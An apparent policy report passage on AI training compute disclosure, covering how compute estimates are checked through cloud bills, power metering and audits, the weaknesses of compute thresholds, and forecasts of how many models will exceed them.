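| Llama 3 70B, with the rest of its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 32% too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the rest of its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 21% too high |

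The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was too low when Epoch AI withheld only that model and too high when it withheld the whole family, so the result depends heavily on the models used for comparison. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose developer used compute unusually efficiently. The method cannot distinguish efficient training from the use of more chips. The average error was a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

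Epoch AI's documentation labels estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of about 31). These ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Each label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more precise than the label suggests. The labels also vary between publications. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP marks GPT-4 as "low-precision", but the documentation uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate. The first label suggests a range of about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the second 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

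### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require about 350 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. In January 2025, Amodei described xAI's Colossus cluster as two to three times as large as DeepSeek's 50,000 chips, or 100,000 to 150,000 chips. That many H100s could finish the run in 98 to 146 days.

xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 about five months later, in July. It could have done a completely new run of this size in between, but the run would have occupied most of the cluster for most of that time unless xAI had added more chips.

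Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 fits equally well if the model was built on Grok-3, because its database counts the compute of both models when one builds on another. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, so Grok 4 could be Grok-3 with another 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which would take 100,000 chips less than two weeks. The total doesn't show whether this happened, and the difference between the two models' estimates is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

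The comparison with the American threshold is much more certain. Epoch AI rates its Grok-3 estimate as high-precision, which presumably means within a factor of 3. If the Grok 4 estimate is equally precise, the true figure lies between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is entirely above the threshold of 10^26.

### Cloud bills and electricity meters

If a developer rents its chips, its reported figure can be checked against the cloud company's records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists chip-hours, chip types, network connections and power draw among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection. He rates this as a check that regulators could use now.

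The chip-hours set an upper limit on the compute. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, rented H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 17 million GPU-hours. If the cloud company had billed for only 5 million, the chips would have had to run faster than their 16-bit peak, so the developer must have used a faster number format, rented chips elsewhere or overstated the compute. A bill for 40 million would be less conclusive, because the developer might have understated Heron's compute or spent the other 23 million hours on experiments.

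To tell these apart, an inspector needs to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested whether it would still work if the customer tried to disguise the training.

A cloud provider's records cover only its own chips, so they don't show a developer's total computing if the developer divides its work among several providers. Developers that own their data centres, as Google and xAI do, may have no outside provider whose records could be checked. A provider may also have an interest in its customer's success. Patel and colleagues mention that Anthropic has raised billions from Google and Amazon, both of which rent out computing.

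Electricity data can help check figures from developers that own their chips. By Epoch AI's method, an H100 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 2.8 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 138 megawatts. Heron's 17 million GPU-hours would use at most about 23 million kilowatt-hours. The site's electricity bill could show whether it had used that much, but not whether the chips had been training Heron or answering customers' questions.

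A faster meter can help to distinguish training from running finished models. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. The paper tests the method on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be only running finished models. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

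Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way also meant that the operator needed 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. Ansari had noted in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. These results partly fill that gap, but they come from simulations, and the detection method doesn't measure how many operations the training took.

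### Repeating part of the run

Bills and meters cannot confirm the number of training tokens, but a verifier could do so by repeating parts of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for rival governments, in which a data centre trusted by both sides re-runs part of a declared job to confirm that the job took place.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a cheaper verification method for academic research. It combines quick "fingerprints" of the model's behavior with occasional demands to replay part of the training. The verifier can also ask whether the training data included a particular item. More challenges make a false account harder to sustain. If each had a 20% chance of exposing it, a false account would have about a 1% chance of surviving 20 independent challenges.

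Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, and the extra work for the developer was small. If it also works for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, it could confirm the token count, which no outsider has been able to do. But the developer has to cooperate from the start of training, so the method would be of little use for models that already exist.

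### What officials, auditors and employees can add

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand the information behind a compute figure. If it asks for the parameters, tokens, chip types and chip-days, it can do the calculations in this section with better data than the public has. An implied utilisation of 90%, for example, would be a sign that something was wrong. But the numbers would still come from the developer, which could pass these checks by altering all of them consistently. Doing so would be riskier than misleading the public, because the developer could be fined for incorrect answers.

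The Commission can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it, but this is a poor way to check compute. Inspectors with access to the weights could count the model's parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. If they could only test the model's performance, their estimate would be subject to the same errors as Epoch AI's benchmark method. Such an estimate could reveal that a developer had understated its compute by a factor of ten, but not that it had reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

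Illinois will require independent audits. An auditor with access to invoices and job logs could test a compute figure properly, but only if the audit has to cover it. An audit that looked only at whether a company followed its own safety procedures could leave the figure unchecked.

It is unclear whether any authority has audited a compute figure. In October 2026, the European Commission was still reviewing the replies to its first requests, and public descriptions of those requests don't mention training compute. The US Commerce Department collected reports from developers for about a year but hasn't said whether it checked them. The closest thing to a public audit is an illustrative calculation for an unnamed model in the Commission's guidelines.

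Employees may know things that none of these checks would reveal, such as the real number of tokens or the existence of an unreported training run. Few people at a large developer are likely to know the total compute, so a whistleblower's report would more often prompt an investigation than provide a reliable figure. The AI Office could then request specific records that it hadn't known about.

### Runs that nobody reports

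A wrong compute figure is easier to detect than an undisclosed training run. If a developer understates Heron's compute, an investigator has a model to examine, a claim to test and a period for which to request bills. If the developer trains a model secretly, the investigator has none of these and can rule out the run only by accounting for the chips that could have been used.

Large data centres make it difficult to rule out an unreported training run. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size performs 10^25 operations in ten hours and 10^26 in about four days. To rule out an unreported run above the American threshold, an inspector would have to account for about 99% of the site's chip-hours over a year, or 99.9% for the European threshold. A developer could also spread the run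 over several sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two approaches to the problem. Data centre operators could keep a register of all their jobs and show that too few chip-hours remain for a large training run. Alternatively, they could divide the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Chips usually exchange parameter updates constantly during training, and slow connections would make this impractical across groups. An inspector would then need to check only the connections, but the operator could no longer train large models on those chips.

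*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests starting from the models instead. If verifiers could match every publicly available model to a confirmed run, they could infer that a large unreported run was unlikely. This would work well against a developer that wanted to sell its hidden model, but it wouldn't reveal a model that only the developer's staff use. If the developer kept Osprey private and released only the smaller model trained on Osprey's text, the smaller model would match its own confirmed run, and inspectors would learn about Osprey only if they asked where the text came from.

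Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed all the relevant runs. The European Commission's enforcement powers have since made it easier to demand records, but they don't provide a way to measure compute independently.

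A counter built into each chip could in principle reveal both wrong numbers and missing runs, since it would record operations whether or not the developer reported them. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another four years.

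## The case for compute disclosure and the objections to it

The argument for making developers disclose training compute has four premises:

1. Training compute is a useful indicator of a model's capability or risk.
2. Whoever receives the figure can act on it in time.
3. The benefits of disclosure exceed its costs.
4. The thresholds that lawmakers attach to the figure stay meaningful as AI develops.

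Critics have challenged all four. Many of their objections concern compute thresholds rather than disclosure itself, and a compute figure can be useful even if it is a poor trigger for legal requirements.

### Does compute indicate capability or risk?

Heim and Koessler point out that training compute is related to how well a model predicts, prediction to capability, and capability to risk, but that each relationship is imprecise. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and other abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

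Heim and Koessler still think compute has an advantage over a benchmark score, because a developer that doesn't change its methods can't reduce compute without weakening the model, whereas it might lower its score on one test and keep the model almost as useful. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, governments could track chips and energy to see who was preparing one, and could roughly predict how good the model would be.

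But methods have changed quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP after about two years. At the faster rate, this would take about seven months.

Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which does better on many tasks when it has more time. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats longer computation as a different problem from efficiency, because the developer gains capability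 without using any more training compute.

Distillation further weakens the connection between training compute and capability, since a small model can gain abilities from a large one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will become widely available less than a year after they appear, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that models people can run and modify on their own machines may fall below the European threshold.

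### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known counterexample. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

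Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods for teaching models to reason, which let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still get the same performance.

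Epoch AI warns that this ratio is rough and varies between benchmarks. If the ratio holds for GPT-4.5, which Epoch earlier estimated took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a developer could match that model on some tasks with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

The comparison covers only the final runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also expected the drop in final-run compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget, and developers would then have to increase the whole budget again.

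Epoch AI therefore predicted GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run, which suggests the prediction was right. But OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for any of the three models.

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over that amount but wasn't clearly better than its competitors. A twofold or threefold difference in compute is therefore a poor guide to which leading model is more capable, though a hundredfold difference between models from the same period probably still indicates a large difference in capability.

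### Compute as a first filter

One reply is to accept most of these objections and use compute for a narrower purpose. In September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers to advise California on AI policy. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as an easy first filter for finding models or companies that deserve a closer look. They note, among other defects, that compute doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how people use it.

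Heim and Koessler had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that place little burden on developers, such as notification, while more precise measures, such as tests of a model's capabilities, should determine which safety precautions a developer must take. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

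The AI researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is stronger against a rule that sets a developer's risk management requirements based on compute alone than against one that only requires the developer to notify someone.

But the filter argument works well only for models that exceed the threshold, where a closer look can clear the harmless ones. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold may never be examined, and more efficient training, longer computation at the time of use, and distillation all make this more likely.

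European law has a partial remedy. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold, and the Commission can consider other evidence, such as benchmark results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. California's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision.

The weak connection between compute and capability is a less serious objection to disclosure. If OpenAI had published the compute for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, researchers could have measured how much compute the new methods saved instead of inferring it from rough estimates. Compute figures are useful when they depart from the trend, provided nobody treats a low figure as proof that a model is harmless.

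### When the recipient needs the figure

Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to impose duties on a training run if those duties depend on the model's capabilities or effects on society, because the developer finds out only afterwards that they apply. A compute threshold avoids this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments need a way to pause dangerous AI development, prefers compute thresholds partly for this reason. It also argues that tests can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose.

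The table uses Kestrel, the invented model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP whose developer must notify the European Commission by 25 January 2027. It assumes the developer releases Kestrel in September 2027.

| | Filed before training | Published at release | Supplied on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A regulator | Everyone | The authority that asks |
| When | By 25 January 2027 | September 2027 | After the authority decides to ask |
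| Kind of number | A forecast | A final count | A forecast or a final count |
| What the recipient can still affect | Security during training, plans for testing | How people use, buy or criticise the model | The outcome of an investigation |
| Legal position | Required in the European Union above 10^25 FLOP | Apparently not required anywhere | Required in the European Union, with exceptions for open-source models |

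*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes how a government could use advance notice of a training run. At first, officials would only know about the run. Later they could require a risk assessment before it began, similar to the safety case a nuclear power plant operator has to make. Eventually they could approve or refuse individual runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

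Advance notice is useful even without these powers, because officials can ask how the developer will protect the model's weights from theft while there is still time to improve the protection. But plans change, so a regulator that relies on the forecast also needs a corrected figure when training ends.

A compute figure supplied on request gives officials little warning, because they must already have a reason to ask. It is more useful for investigating a particular company. A figure published at a model's release comes too late to affect training, but people outside government can see it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, especially when governments have few resources.

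Of these options, publication at release would be the easiest to add within a year or two. The leading developers already publish a model card with each major model, and those that offer their most advanced models in Europe have to estimate training compute to two significant figures. California's Legislature could add a line for compute to the transparency report it already requires.

A requirement to disclose training compute might survive a free-speech challenge. According to Bommasani and colleagues, American courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. The number of operations used in training is factual, but companies could dispute how to count them, so the law would have to specify a method.

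Mandatory advance notice in the United States would probably take longer. The Commerce Department could reuse the quarterly reporting rule it proposed in 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June 2026. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints.

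ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on criteria it hasn't specified. If so, the federal government is already intervening in frontier AI, but after the developer has finished training. A compute filing could have given officials months more to prepare.

### Trade secrets and the burden of reporting

A total in FLOP reveals little about how a developer built a model. Suppose a rival learns that Heron, another invented model, took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The rival can't tell whether Heron has 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, or 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and it learns nothing about the algorithms or the contents of the data.

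Google's objection to disclosing compute in combination with other facts is harder to dismiss. If a rival can estimate the number of active parameters from Heron's speed and price, it can divide the total training compute by that number to estimate the amount of training data.

A model's total training compute can also reveal its developer's strategy. A company that learned in August 2025 that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 would have had good evidence that it should spend more on post-training. Foreign governments could use such figures to judge how far behind their own developers were and how many chips they would need to catch up.

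A training compute figure probably loses its value to competitors quickly, because other developers soon reproduce what frontier models can do. A law could let developers publish the figure a year late or round it to the nearest power of ten. Either option would protect them from much of the harm of disclosure, and the delayed figure would still be nearly as useful for research.

Bommasani and colleagues think the industry could disclose much more with little harm to other interests. Their rule of thumb is that companies can safely publish what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to a government that keeps it secure. By that rule, the compute used to train a closed model might belong in a confidential report. They don't include training compute among the five areas where they say more transparency would be desirable: how developers acquire data, their safety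 practices, their security, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use.

The direct cost of reporting is small. The Commerce Department expected each company to spend about 330 hours a year on its proposed questionnaire, which covered much more than compute. At $200 an hour, that would cost $66,000. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, using a low rental price for chips, so the questionnaire would cost less than 0.1% as much as one such run. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year.

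Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the real burden to come from disputes about which compute counts, including some that may arise in the future. If a model keeps learning while people use it, a regulator might have to count all the compute used to run it, or define which updates are large enough to matter. If a developer uses a powerful model to discover a better architecture, then trains a second model that falls below the threshold, the regulator would have to decide whether the first model's compute counts towards the second.

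Different states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might exceed the threshold in one state but not in another. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this effort might not improve safety enough to justify it. Their worry is reasonable when an expensive duty depends on the exact compute figure. If the only duty is to publish the figure and explain the method, a developer gains much less by manipulating it.

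### What the public loses if reports are confidential

Confidential reporting answers most of the trade-secret objection, as long as the government can prevent leaks. It keeps the benefits that depend on officials, such as early warning, but gives up most of the benefits to everyone else.

When developers don't disclose training compute, research suffers first. Epoch AI's database has compute figures or estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it lists for 2023. Researchers use these data to measure efficiency, cost and growth, and lawmakers rely on the results when they choose thresholds. A regulator with confidential figures could do this research itself, but outsiders couldn't check it or combine the figures with their own data.

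Without disclosure, the public also loses a way to notice when a company fails to comply. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many did nothing. Developers likewise decide whether they exceed California's threshold. A published compute figure would give a journalist or competitor a reason to question that decision.

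Lawmakers could have developers send the exact figure and method to a regulator, and publish only the order of magnitude and whether the model exceeds the threshold. Partial publication is already common for safety plans. Frontier AI rules typically make developers publish these plans, often in redacted form, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

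Disclosure doesn't guarantee that anything improves. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change, and recommend a concrete plan for using what companies disclose. For compute, such a plan could be as modest as a public register, a standard method and an official who compares the figures each year.

### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

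A fixed threshold captures more models as training runs grow. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81), where the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

They started with the world's total AI compute and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. They left out the incomplete 2024 data when fitting these trends.

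Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure depends heavily on how much companies invest and how many can afford the largest training runs.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
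|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

Both forecasts may undercount the total number of models, because they use Epoch AI's list of notable ones. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its further-trained versions as one, whereas a law might count them separately. But some of the models will never be available in Europe or the United States, so the laws there won't apply to them. It will be hard to tell whether the forecast for 2027 was right, since most leading developers don't publish their compute.

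If the forecasts are roughly right, exceeding 10^26 FLOP will soon no longer mean that a model is among the most advanced. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030. A model just above the threshold would then have used about 1/2,000 as much training compute as the largest model. A regulator could still handle short filings for 235 models, but it would struggle to examine each one closely.

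It is unclear whether lawmakers should raise or lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower it, since better methods make smaller runs more capable. They also see reasons to raise it, for example if the models it covers prove safe, or if cheaper chips lead small companies that can't afford the paperwork to cross it. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three or six months.

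A threshold could instead rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer can't apply the rule without knowing the size of the largest run. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another developer has secretly used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the correct threshold is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule would therefore require more disclosure than a fixed threshold, at least from the developer with the largest run.

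### Rules based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. One example they give is to cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Start-ups would be exempt, and lawmakers wouldn't have to revise this trigger as often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

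Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as whole companies, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. At an AI developer, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government could steal an important algorithm, and neither risk depends on the compute used to train any particular model.

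Models can also be more dangerous in combination than separately. A developer might have one model that is good at acting autonomously but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. A rule that applies to each model separately might not cover the danger of connecting them. Hundreds of small models working together could also each stay below a compute threshold that a single large model would exceed.

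Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on general company characteristics, such as the number of employees, because small firms can build influential models, and they cite DeepSeek as an example. A threshold based on AI spending is better targeted, but one set at $1 billion would probably still exclude some capable developers. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on R&D compute in the periods they disclosed.

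Compute figures would still have a use under the company approach, which determines who has to report but leaves lawmakers to decide what the report must contain. A company above the spending threshold could report the compute of every large model it trains, without any dispute about whether a particular model is covered.

### Total compute, capability tests and registered clusters

Disclosing a company's total annual R&D compute would show growth that a figure for a single model can miss. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's, even though OpenAI's total R&D compute grew. The total would include compute used for failed runs, synthetic data and distillation, without anyone having to assign it to a model. But it wouldn't indicate which model, if any, is dangerous. It would also reveal more about a company's plans than a figure for a finished model, so it may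 be better suited to a confidential report.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. If the aim is to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks, a test of hacking ability is far more relevant than a count of operations, and outsiders may be able to repeat it. But regulators have to agree on which tests to trust before relying on them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look. One solution is to use compute or company spending to decide which developers must test for such abilities and publish the results.

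Governments could also register large computing clusters. This wouldn't depend on a developer disclosing a training run, and it would cover computers used to run models as well as train them. Belfield suggests that owners of large data centres could later send auditors anonymous reports of how they use their chips. In one proposal he describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be in use for an unreported run.

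Registration has weaknesses of its own. A list of clusters doesn't show which models their owners have trained. *The Closing Window* warns that as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models on clusters too small to register. In the extreme case, a single consumer GPU would be enough. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that machines exchange updates less often in reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to spread training over several sites. Detecting a large run would then require adding together clusters in different places.
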